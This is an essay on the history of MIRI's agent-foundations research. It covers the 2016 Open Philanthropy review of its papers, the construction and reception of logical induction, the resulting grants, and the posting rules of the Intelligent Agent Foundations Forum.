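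No program can compute probabilities that respect every logical relation between statements, so earlier researchers had looked for programs whose estimates approach such probabilities in the long run. A program like this might give a silly estimate of a computation's result until it had run the computation, "which defeats the purpose", as *Inductive Coherence* puts it. The paper defines a stricter property, which requires estimates to converge both for any single statement and along any infinite sequence of statements in which each implies the next. It proves that some algorithm has this property.

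*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) approaches logical uncertainty through statistics. It considers a learner that sees the results of small computations and tries to predict the results of much larger ones. The larger the computation, the longer the learner waits to find out whether it was right. The learner chooses among a collection of forecasters, and the obvious method, following the one with the smallest total error so far, fails when delays are long.

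A simplified version of their example uses four fair coins. Each forecaster predicts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and the fourth a thousand times, and learns how a coin landed only after making all the predictions about it. The penalty for each prediction is the square of its error. A cautious forecaster who always gives heads a 50% chance loses 0.25 per prediction. A gambler who is always certain of heads loses 0 per prediction if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. Suppose the coins land tails, tails, heads, tails.

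| Coin | Result | Predictions | Cautious, total loss | Gambler, total loss | Cautious, one prediction per coin | Gambler, one prediction per coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tails | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | Tails | 10 | 2.75 | 11 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | Heads | 100 | 27.75 | 11 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 4 | Tails | 1,000 | 277.75 | 1,011 | 1 | 3 |

The gambler is far behind after two coins, well ahead after the third and far behind again after the fourth. These swings never stop, because each new coin outweighs all the earlier ones combined. Garrabrant and colleagues fixed this by counting a prediction only if the forecaster made it after getting feedback on the last one that counted. Here that means one prediction per coin, as in the last two columns, and over many coins the cautious forecaster pulls steadily ahead. They proved that if some available forecaster makes the best possible predictions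 on part of the sequence, their algorithm's predictions there will approach that forecaster's. They also wrote that the algorithm was not practical, and that calling their bounds on its speed weak would be "an understatement".

### What the reviewers objected to

Both outside reviewers of the delay paper doubted that its proofs were rigorous. One wrote that "the validity of the results cannot be established", though the proof could probably be repaired with considerable effort, and listed several problems in a step called Lemma 7. One problem was that the proof applied a limit on the chance of passing some threshold to a threshold that itself depended on chance, but such a limit holds only for a threshold fixed in advance. With a die, for example, the chance of rolling at least 6 is one in six, but the chance of rolling at least whatever number comes up is 1.

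The reviewer suggested proving the limit separately for each fixed number of comparisons. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor published an erratum on the other gaps in the lemma. In the revised paper, Garrabrant and colleagues add up the limits over every possible number of comparisons, much as the reviewer proposed. The reviewer was unfamiliar with MIRI's research but found a gap by reading closely, and MIRI accepted the point without any argument about AI.

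The other outside reviewer objected to the coin example itself, arguing that the cautious forecaster does as well as anyone on average. The disagreement turns on the definition of "regret", which measures how much worse a forecaster does than its best rival. Garrabrant and colleagues pick the best rival after the coins have landed. If one gambler always bets on heads and another on tails, one of them has always just been right about the longest run, so the cautious forecaster keeps looking bad. The reviewer averaged over the coin tosses before choosing the rival, in which case neither gambler is expected to win. Each side was right under its own definition, so checking the algebra more carefully would not have settled the matter. Garrabrant and colleagues would have had to explain why their definition suited the problem.

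Novelty was hard to judge. One outside reviewer believed that the delay paper was the only one to study unbounded delays. The other listed about ten works on delayed feedback and wrote that some of them already allowed unbounded delays. That reviewer still thought the paper's two main results were new, but that one was trivial. The revised version cites a work the reviewer said was missing, but it still describes another as assuming bounded delays, which the reviewer had said was wrong. Neither reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* knew of an earlier version of its result, and one named a relevant line of research that the paper didn't cite.

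Open Philanthropy had asked for concrete estimates of difficulty, such as how long a graduate student would need to make comparable progress. For the delay paper, one reviewer answered that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought that an expert such as a junior professor would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write up a correct proof. The reviewer who gave the lower estimate mistakenly described the main result as showing only that the algorithm finishes in finite time, although the theorem is about the algorithm's predictions approaching the best ones. Soares called that review "quite good", agreed with "pretty much all of it", and accepted that the algorithm was easy to come up with.

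The reflection paper's outside reviewer gave a very different answer, estimating that "about 20 people in the world" had the background to start such a project immediately, though one of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had built such a tower of self-checking in a general-purpose logic before. The reviewer also noticed two omissions that a non-expert might miss. Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program, and they had apparently not built the part that would check proofs inside the logic.

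The most serious complaints were about relevance. An outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* pointed out that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time. An algorithm that takes 2^(2^n) steps, for example, needs about four billion for n = 5 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideal theories of induction were uncomputable, so he took "doubly exponential" mainly to mean "computable", and he considered that progress. A reviewer of the delay paper thought it "self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises because computing power is limited.

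An adviser raised a different worry about *Inductive Coherence*. Its guarantee covers what a program will eventually believe, but a real system has to act after a limited time. The guarantee allows the program to be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing. The adviser preferred research such as double Q-learning, in which researchers found that a popular learning algorithm systematically overestimated the rewards its actions would bring, then fixed the problem and improved performance. Soares agreed that such work was worth doing but expected other researchers to do it anyway. He thought the real disagreement was over how hard it would be to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI was developed first.

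None of the nine public reviews could settle that, and some reviewers admitted they were relying on taste. The same adviser wrote that the coherence result "doesn't feel to my aesthetic like the sort of deep result" that illuminates other things. An outside reviewer called its significance largely "a subjective question". Another, who had looked at two or three other MIRI papers "not very carefully", wrote that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". That remark is weak evidence about the papers, but it shows how quickly an expert can form an opinion of a newcomer's taste.

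### Soares's forecasts

Before sending the papers out, Beckstead asked Soares to predict the reviews, so that the funder would know in advance which results MIRI thought should count. Soares gave probabilities for bad, middling ("meh") and good reviews, and warned that he had not thought very hard about them. The reviewers wrote prose instead of choosing one of these ratings, so the last column of the table is an interpretation. "Optimal Predictors" was an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, and its reviews are not public.

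| Paper and judges | Bad | Middling | Good | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, outside reviewer | 25% | 65% | 10% | Good: "an important milestone" |
| Reflection, advisers on progress | 25% | 25% | 50% | Good: "a meaningful step forward" for one, an advance on a natural approach for the other |
| Reflection, advisers on AI risk | 55% | 30% | 15% | Middling to bad: "fairly typical" and "less promising than usual" |
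| Coherence, outside reviewers | 20% | 60% | 20% | Middling to bad: clear and apparently correct, but neither reviewer was excited |
| Coherence, advisers on progress | 15% | 40% | 45% | Bad to middling in the one public review |
| Coherence, advisers on AI risk | 45% | 35% | 20% | Middling to bad in the one public review |
| Delays, outside reviewers | 35% | 57% | 8% | Bad: gaps in the proof, and "very little" added to what was known |
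| Optimal Predictors, outside reviewers | 40% | 35% | 25% | "Very mixed", in the funder's words |

Soares gave no separate figures for how the advisers would view the delay paper, but expected their views to be similar to those on *Inductive Coherence*, or slightly worse on progress. The only adviser whose review of the paper is public found that it hardly addressed the problem.

MIRI (2016) described the reviews in its grant announcement as "generally negative" and mostly in line with these low-confidence predictions. The numbers don't support the second claim very well. If the coherence reviews count as middling and the delay reviews as bad, Soares gave the outside verdicts on the three published papers probabilities of 10%, 60% and 35%, which multiply to 2.1%. Someone who knew nothing and gave each grade a one-in-three chance would have got 3.7%. Counting the delay reviews as middling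 raises Soares's figure only to 3.4%. His low score is mostly due to the reflection paper, and three papers are far too few to grade a forecaster.

His written comments predicted the reviews better. He expected reviewers to find *Inductive Coherence* well written and correct but to be unsure whether the mathematics was hard or what it was for, which is close to what they wrote. He also correctly predicted that they would complain that the delay paper ignored standard simplifications.

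He clearly underestimated, twice, how well the outside reviewers would understand the mathematics. He thought that most readers would not understand the reflection paper and that a few would dismiss it because of Gödel's theorem, but its outside reviewer correctly explained why the theorem didn't rule it out. He also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one of them found the gap in Lemma 7.

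### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that reviewers had generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the reflection paper as a notable exception. The output as a whole was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought "unsupervised" was important, because a supervised student would have done substantially more in the same time.

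That comparison is quite harsh as a judgement on newcomers, and it hides differences between the papers and between their authors. The four written papers had seven authors, and a single figure for all four averages a paper that few people could have started with one that a reviewer would set as a short exercise. Kumar was already a major contributor to the HOL software, and Soares wrote that MIRI had submitted the reflection paper mainly because of Kumar's part in it. The best-reviewed paper therefore came partly from someone with experience in an established field, where reviewers knew what good work looked like. A funder deciding about the next hire can't learn from five results how much of the difference came from the person, the topic and the supervision.

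The advisers generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy called its overall conclusion about relevance "particularly tentative" because some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if done well.

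Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead of $1.5 million a year for two, though this was still MIRI's largest grant to date. Staff thought they could justify anything from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose the figure they felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". Several of their reasons had little to do with the papers: MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early, it might bring more technical people into the field, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. The grant is therefore a poor guide to how highly the funder rated the theorems. The decision still directly affected newcomers, because the larger grant would have paid for several of them to join.

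Open Philanthropy's staff were also not confident that they fully understood MIRI's research, and wrote that "it is difficult to find people who are clearly qualified to assess its work". They counted this uncertainty in MIRI's favour, because few other funders were likely to support the research if it was better than it looked. In 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support*, 2017).

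In August 2026, commenters on *What just happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field, were still arguing over whether MIRI should have had more money in 2016. One thought the money would have paid for a small team to attempt its own self-improving AI. The retrospective's author answered that the plan began with solving agent foundations, so it would have failed without doing much harm. Another commenter, who had found the main result behind MIRI's work on cooperation between programs, called agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" but didn't think it had much connection to the AI systems now under development, which would mean the advisers were right about relevance.

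### Can a forecast of misunderstanding excuse a bad review?

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI predicted before the poor reviews came in that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Soares wrote afterwards that the choice of problems was "very much a question of mathematical intuition". He said that "transferring the reasoning behind inchoate mathematical intuitions" was really difficult, and hoped that a track record would eventually make the intuitions easier to judge.

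A bad review can be evidence against MIRI's research even if MIRI predicted it. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that the research is good. If reviewers would be unimpressed by 80% of good research and 80% of poor research, a bad review shouldn't change the donor's estimate. But if they would be unimpressed by 60% of good research and 90% of poor research, a bad review should lower the estimate to 40%, since 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4. MIRI could still have predicted the bad review in the second case, because both kinds of research usually get one.

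To dismiss the reviews completely, MIRI would have to hold that the reviewers couldn't tell good work from bad, which would make their praise worthless too, including their praise for the reflection paper. The reviewers clearly did distinguish between the papers, but MIRI could reply that they could do this only where the work resembled something they already knew. That would make outside reviewers least reliable on the work MIRI valued most, since Soares thought its most interesting results came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches", meaning problems that didn't suit the standard methods of computer science.

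MIRI valued *Inductive Coherence* and the delay paper mainly as a pair, and Soares agreed that neither was compelling on its own. Respecting the logical relations between statements and learning from statistical patterns both seem necessary for good reasoning, but the simplest methods for doing each turned out to be incompatible. Soares had counted the two papers as a single result, so the review's separate verdicts put MIRI at a real disadvantage. But the adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* had read MIRI's blog post about the pair, correctly identified the conflict between the two methods as the more interesting part, and was still "not super optimistic".

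The advisers mostly described the papers' contents accurately, but they had to guess why MIRI wanted the results. One had to "extrapolate a fair amount" to connect *Inductive Coherence* with safety. Another was "not entirely sure what obstacles MIRI has in mind" and speculated about the delay paper. MIRI can fairly say that reviewers who don't know why it wanted a result will underrate its relevance, but this doesn't answer complaints about a proof or about how easy a result was to get. Soares accepted most of those complaints.

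Daniel Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, offered the best available check, because he had put in the time that MIRI said was necessary. All five results belonged to highly reliable agent design, which is part of agent foundations. After more than 100 hours of conversations and drafts, Dewey and his colleagues had not managed to write a detailed case for this work that seemed both persuasive and faithful to MIRI's views. Dewey instead used a simpler case, much like Bensinger's argument that people confused about the basics probably won't find a safe design. In Dewey's version, even small design mistakes could be catastrophic.

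Soares replied that this was "a decent summary", with some corrections. He thought that small mistakes early in a design would make a system very hard to align, and that a seriously flawed system would more often fail to work than cause a catastrophe. Dewey could now state the case in a form that MIRI broadly accepted, but he gave only about a 10% chance that the research, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build aligned AI. He still wanted to fund some of it, partly because few others would. Lack of time wasn't the main reason for doubt, at least for him. In the same exchange, though, Dewey wrote that he was confused about whether MIRI chose its problems by thinking about particular ways in which AI could fail.

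Dewey also considered whether social distance from academia could explain the lack of interest, and he thought it did for MIRI's work on decision theory. He believed this work was a significant advance, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. He based this belief mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work. He knew of no similar group of outside AI researchers who had studied the rest of the agenda closely and been convinced by it. This is a reasonable way to test a claim of being misunderstood, because if work is good but hard to understand, people who study it closely should think better of it than people who don't.

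The evidence from Open Philanthropy's own advisers is mixed on this test. Christiano had thought about the relevant topics for longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, as MIRI would have predicted. But he might equally have spent so long on those topics because he already found them promising. The advisers also weren't neutral, since people who know enough to judge a small field usually have a research programme of their own in it. As MIRI pointed out in its announcement, all four had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out a different programme. One adviser's list of better approaches than the delay paper's included work by Christiano and Steinhardt, though the adviser acknowledged that it was "a very biased sampling".

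MIRI's reasons did not become much easier to find. *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, a LessWrong post from June 2020, was still an attempt to identify the possible arguments for making this research a priority. MIRI's more concrete defence in 2016 was that the two papers the reviewers liked least had led directly to logical induction, which was then unpublished.

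## Logical induction and the dispute over its relevance

Logical induction was the fifth result that MIRI submitted to Open Philanthropy's 2016 review. MIRI had not written it up yet and wanted it kept confidential, so only Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano heard it presented and reviewed it. MIRI thought the result was more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy expected to stay uncertain about that until it could examine a paper.

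*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, September 2016) is about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Mathematicians do this informally all the time. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to trust the twin prime conjecture more, but they had no theory of how much more. Ordinary probability theory covers uncertainty that only observation can reduce, whereas thinking alone should change the probability of a mathematical statement. Andrew Critch's seminar slides on *Logical Induction* illustrate the difference with a ten-sided die and the tenth digit of √10. The chance of rolling a 7 stays at 10% however long someone thinks about the die, but the probability that the digit is a 7 might fall from 10% after a minute to 1% after a day, and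 eventually to 0%.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. They imagine a market in shares of every statement of a formal language. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day, a slow process of deduction adds newly proved theorems to a list, and the market sets new prices. The traders are computer programs that use the price history to decide what to buy and sell. Each program's computing time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the day's number, such as its square or cube.

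A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and the proof arrives on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 before the proof, the most it could ever have lost. From day 10 on, every 50-cent share is worth $1, so its profit grows without limit. A trader that makes its money by placing larger and larger bets doesn't count, because its possible losses are unlimited.

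Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose mathematicians have proved that at least one of two statements is true, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 50 cents, and the pair is certain to be worth at least $1, even if nobody ever proves or disproves either statement.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a market a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it. Their main theorem is that, for any process of deduction, a computer program can produce the prices of a logical inductor.

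Their standard example is a distant digit of π. They choose the digits' positions using the Ackermann function, which is easy to describe but grows so fast that the digits are hard to compute. On the usual definition, its first three values are 3, 7 and 61, and the digits at those decimal places of π are 1, 6 and 5. The fourth value is too large for any computer to write out in full. On day *n* the market has to price the claim that the *n*th of these digits is a 7. A logical inductor's price approaches the sensible 10 cents. The table shows what happens at other prices if 100 out of 1,000 such digits are 7s.

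| Price of each claim | What a trader does | Cash when trading 1,000 shares | Payout on the 100 true claims | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents | Sells | Receives $150 | Pays $100 | $50 |
| 10 cents | Has no reason to trade | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 4 cents | Buys | Pays $40 | Receives $100 | $60 |

The trader may have to wait a very long time for old bets to pay out before it risks more money, but the definition doesn't limit how long it can wait. A market that kept the price at 15 cents or 4 cents would therefore lose without limit. Once deduction reaches a particular digit, the price of the claim that it is a 7 goes to $1 or to zero. The result depends on the digits being unpredictable, meaning that no efficient method can pick out a group of them where 7s are unusually common or rare. If such a method existed, some trader would use it, and the price would have to change to match.

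The same reasoning applies to patterns among theorems. If a fast program keeps generating statements that are all provable, the market's price for each new one approaches $1 long before it is proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures before anyone could prove them.

When traders can see the current prices, their trades depend on the prices, which in turn depend on the trades. For example, the statement "this statement's price today is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy it, and false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell it. If traders can switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change, so that between a price where a trader buys and a price where it sells,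 there is one where it does neither. The statement's price ends up extremely close to 50 cents, and no efficient method can determine whether it is above or below.

The program that sets the prices works through a list of all possible traders, caps what each can lose, and merges them into one firm. Traders further down the list and traders with larger budgets get smaller weights, so that the firm can never lose more than $2. Each day the program looks for prices at which the firm would gain almost nothing. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so prices that prevent the firm from exploiting the market also prevent every trader from doing so.

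### New researchers and two weak papers

Most of the authors had been at MIRI for about a year or less. *Final fundraiser day* (MIRI, 2015), posted at the end of August, introduced the recruits. Jessica Taylor had started that month, soon after a master's degree at Stanford. Critch, who had a mathematics PhD from Berkeley and had worked as an algorithmic stock trader, was due to start the next day. Scott Garrabrant, who was new to alignment, was still finishing a mathematics PhD at UCLA. He had attended MIRI's summer fellows programme and was regularly posting results on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. MIRI (2015) announced his arrival as a full-time researcher at the end of the year, roughly nine months before the paper.

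In MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Nate Soares credited the result to Garrabrant, who had been trying to combine the aims of *Inductive Coherence* and the paper on delayed feedback. Soares considered neither paper compelling on its own. A market can both respect logical relations and learn statistical patterns, because traders can profit from either kind of mistake. If two claims can't both be true and each costs 70 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.40 in total and owe at most $1. If a claim about a digit of π is overpriced at 15 cents, another trader can sell that.

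Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's average error goes to zero on any series of claims where an efficient program could find each answer before the next prediction is due. The delay paper had already used much the same condition for its coins.

A reviewer who graded the two papers separately would have missed most of their value, which lay in the conflict between their methods. But a funder can't excuse a weak paper just because it might combine with another, since nearly any paper might. Researchers can help by saying publicly what is missing. MIRI described the conflict about six months before it announced the solution, and a reviewer given both papers and that description could at least have checked mathematically whether the conflict was real.

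Soares's forecasts for the review are weaker evidence of foresight because, when he made them, he already knew what the two papers had led to. He gave a 70% chance that Christiano would regard the papers together as legitimate progress. The email asking for his predictions lists a "secret result" that only Christiano and Dewey would see.

### Reception and the 2017 grant

Outsiders had an unusually good way to judge this paper. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of reasoning about unproved statements. Many came from philosophers, logicians and statisticians, including I. J. Good in 1950 and Ian Hacking in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors to have only two of these properties, that a computer can run them and that no efficient trader can exploit them, and proved that ten more follow. No method could have all 17, because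 some are incompatible. Readers didn't need to share MIRI's research taste to find this impressive, since much of the list was decades older than MIRI's interest in the problem. They could still dispute how well the method did, because several of the properties hold only in the limit of infinite time.

The paper reached academic readers quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues posted it on 21 September 2016 on the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, where theoretical computer scientists share new work. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), a mathematics blog post, presented it as an answer to fundamental questions about which guesses in mathematics are reasonable. A University of Cambridge talk on *Logical Induction* covered its implications for alignment. A shorter version by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical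 Non-Omniscience*, appeared at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge.

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years for MIRI. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the 2016 grant and close to the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had decided against. The main reason, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, was a very positive review of logical induction by an outside machine-learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by the machine-learning community and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

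This is close to what Ruby Bloom calls eigen-evaluation, since the review carried weight partly because other respected people thought highly of the reviewer. How much one enthusiast should count also depends on how many people read the paper. If each reader has a 10% chance of loving a mediocre paper, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight readers will. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not generally make a comparable grant because of such a review alone. It also considered MIRI's history and distinctive perspective, and worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI now that it had made other grants in the field.

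MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) accurately reported that the funder had "updated favorably" about MIRI's technical output. Open Philanthropy had become more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. The balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical that the research was valuable.

### The case for relevance

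Standard models in economics, game theory and AI often assume a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. MIRI gave the example of an AI system that learns what people want by watching them and sees someone make a losing chess move. If the system assumes that the player foresaw everything, it must conclude that the player wanted to lose. A model of a limited reasoner allows for the obvious explanation that the player missed something. Logical induction is one such model, and it is exact enough to prove theorems with.

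In his reply to the reviewers, Soares argued more broadly that choosing actions well is itself a problem of logical uncertainty. An AI system has to choose the action that leads to the best outcome, but how good each action's outcome would be is a fixed fact that no system can fully compute.

Garrabrant and colleagues also cited a precedent for their hope that their market would inspire practical methods for logical questions. No computer can run Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, but many practical machine learning methods resemble it in that they consult many experts and reward the accurate ones. The precedent is suggestive at best, because the resemblance doesn't show that Solomonoff's theory produced these methods.

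The theorem's bearing on self-trust is harder to judge. A logical inductor has a workable kind of self-trust, despite the Gödelian limits that the reflection paper had to work around. Conditional on its later considering a claim likely, it assigns the claim a high probability now. An adviser who reviewed the reflection paper had already guessed that systems reasoning with probabilities would escape these limits. Soares mostly agreed, and offered logical induction as recent progress towards making that intuition exact. This was a real gain in clarity, but it also strengthens the adviser's case that the problem would not matter in practice, since the guess was offered as a reason to think so.

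### The case against

One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had objected that *Inductive Coherence* guaranteed only what a program would eventually believe, and the same objection applies to logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so its prices could be nonsense for the first billion days. No finite test could therefore show whether a system meets the criterion.

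There is also no general way to compute how long a provable statement's price will take to settle near $1. Suppose a program could name, for any provable statement and any level below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the price would always stay above that level. A mathematician could then test whether a statement is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a day after a level's deadline when the price is not above that level. If the statement has no proof, its price stays below some level short of $1, so the second search will succeed. One of the searches would therefore always end, which would give a general method for deciding what is provable, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no such method exists.

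The theorem also left open how a deterministic agent should reason about actions it won't take, a question at the centre of MIRI's agenda. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow from a false statement. In 1993, for example, they could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, a certain strange kind of elliptic curve would exist. A logical inductor may well assign sensible probabilities to such claims before it learns the answer, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee this. One adviser doubted that work on logical uncertainty would help with the question about actions at all, while Soares thought any full solution would need such work.

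Doubts about learned systems would remain even if someone fixed these gaps. One adviser who reviewed the reflection paper expected future AI systems to be heuristic reasoners that use logic only when it helps. Another, judging by the recent history of AI, thought anyone was unlikely to gain a principled understanding of how practical systems reason. Soares didn't dispute that this was the likely default. He replied that if heuristics approximate an ideal that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either, so it matters to get the ideal right. His point is fair for a system designed to approximate an ideal. But engineers who train a neural network choose its data and training objective and don't write the rules by which it reasons. For logical induction to help them, someone would have to show that the network's reasoning resembles the ideal closely enough for the theorems to be informative,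 or find a way to train it so that it does.

### The end of the programme

MIRI shifted its focus away from agent foundations soon after the paper. According to its 2024 strategy update, it focused mainly on engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020. The 2017 grant was for general support, so the praise for logical induction helped win funding for an organisation that was turning to other work. When Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years in 2019, it saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as before.

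MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* announced that MIRI had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and had made public communication and policy its top priority. At the end of June the agent-foundations team, including Garrabrant, left to work independently. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024), a co-author of *Inductive Coherence*, wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By then he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. He had spent much of his research time that year on the decision itself, and then on applying for grants and looking for work.

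The parting surprised one reader of the newsletter in which MIRI (2024) explained it. MIRI now wanted governments to halt frontier AI development, and the reader pointed out that a halt is useful only if somebody uses the extra time to solve the problems. MIRI cited lack of time and did not claim to have found a flaw in the research. Its decision is therefore better evidence that the work was unlikely to matter soon enough than it is about whether logical induction could ever matter for safety, on which it is poor evidence. Open Philanthropy's advisers had given a similar warning about timing in 2016, for the case where deep learning succeeded quickly.

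A funder could reasonably take the theorem as proof that Garrabrant was worth backing, whatever he did next. But neither it nor more theorems of the same kind could show that he was working on the right problem. Garrabrant and colleagues did suggest a test that might have been more informative, which was to take a narrow subject and a set of very simple traders, approximate the prices with standard machine-learning methods, and see whether the result learned to respect logical patterns. Failure would make a practical version of logical induction look much less likely, but even after a success, people would still have to argue about whether a safe AI system needs one.

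## The forum's two-likes rule and grants to unknown researchers

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where Scott Garrabrant posted results before MIRI hired him, gave newcomers a way to reach people who might fund or hire them, but its members controlled what the public saw there.

### Two likes from members

The forum opened to outsiders on 18 March 2015. According to MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015), the forum was for technical discussion of the problems on MIRI's agenda and similar ones. According to *Welcome, new contributors!*, many early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or had written about the subject on LessWrong. MIRI wanted a site that newcomers could find and join. It also wanted some distance from LessWrong, because academics who went there to read about decision theory had wondered why people were also discussing polyamory,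 cryonics and Harry Potter.

A non-member could comment or post a link to work hosted elsewhere. At first only members could see the post, and it became public once two members had liked it. Members could reply after the first like. Non-members who had posted a few links to good work of their own would be invited to join, and could then help decide which other newcomers' posts became public by liking them. Standing could therefore compound, as it did for Ada and Ben in the earlier example.

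The rule took little of the members' time, since they could approve a piece with one click and never had to explain a refusal. But it ignored how many members had read the piece. Suppose each member who reads a good piece has a 50% chance of liking it, and each member who reads a weak one has a 20% chance.

| Members who read it | Chance that a good contribution becomes public | Chance that a weak one does |
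|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 4% |
| 5 | 81% | 26% |
| 10 | 99% | 62% |

With two readers, three-quarters of the good work stays hidden, and with ten, most of the weak work gets through. A newcomer whose link never became public couldn't tell whether members had disliked it or hadn't opened it. Outsiders couldn't object to what members had passed over, because they never saw it.

The organisers had taken advice from the founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, and called their own tiers of privileges similar in spirit. An important difference is that anyone can post a question on MathOverflow that everybody sees at once, and other users vote on it afterwards. A reader of an early announcement advised MIRI to explain clearly why it was departing from the most successful site of this kind. The reply agreed that MathOverflow was a very relevant example but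 said only that the new forum's intent differed "in a number of ways".

The most plausible reason for the two-likes rule is that few people could judge the posts. Thousands of mathematicians can check an answer on MathOverflow, so the site can publish first and let them sort good from bad. In 2015, at most a few dozen people could tell whether a post on naturalized induction was useful, and a stream of poor posts might have driven them away.

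Some of the obstacles were unrelated to the quality of newcomers' work. Newcomers had to log in with a Facebook account, which kept out spam but also several productive researchers in Oxford who didn't have one. One newcomer's link got the two likes and became public, but visitors who weren't logged in couldn't see the newcomer's replies to comments on it. The organisers agreed to look at both problems, but had little developer time.

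### Ideas that nobody could formalise yet

The forum's rules on subject matter also reflected a judgement about what good work looked like. Under the first version of the welcome post, anything that people could not yet usefully formalise or model mathematically was off-topic. A reader objected that this seemed to rule out discussing how to formalise something, or working through informal examples to find a principle. The reader also warned that the rule might encourage "cargo cult formalization", in which people add mathematics to an idea because the rules reward it.

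The objection was serious because much of what MIRI later called deconfusion happens before anyone can write down a definition, and the first wording would have kept newcomers from doing that part of the work in public. MIRI changed the wording, and the final version in *Welcome, new contributors!* instead excluded "non-technical philosophizing" unless the author applied it directly to a relevant topic.

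A second critic was angrier, and the change of wording did not help. The rules also excluded general advances in AI and machine learning, and this critic thought that theory detached from working systems would achieve nothing. The critic proposed studying the recommendation engines that show whisky advertisements to alcoholics, because making such a system respect its creators' values would be immediately useful and might teach theorists something. A contributor who was working for MIRI while finishing a master's degree in AI replied that a small demonstration of that kind would be on topic, as would an argument that deep learning can or can't learn human values, but that a report on how well deep learning performed on standard tasks would not.

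The two disagreed mainly about time. The critic expected human-level AI within 10 to 15 years and asked whether MIRI would have practical results by then. The contributor thought AI was fairly unlikely to arrive that soon, and that the problem had to be solved first for a computer with unlimited computing power. Nine years later MIRI gave lack of time as its reason for turning away from agent foundations, so the critic had asked the right question. The forum's rules made it harder for people who shared the critic's view to contribute, and a newcomer who read only the forum would rarely have seen that view.

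### The Alignment Forum changes the rule

LessWrong's developers launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 with 50 to 100 members, mostly researchers at organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind and their collaborators. They said the number would grow "rarely and slowly". Everyone else posted on LessWrong, where anybody could read and reply straight away. A member or moderator could then promote the post or comment to the Alignment Forum. Newcomers no longer needed approval to post publicly, only to appear on the Alignment Forum, which established researchers used so that they didn't have to read everything else.

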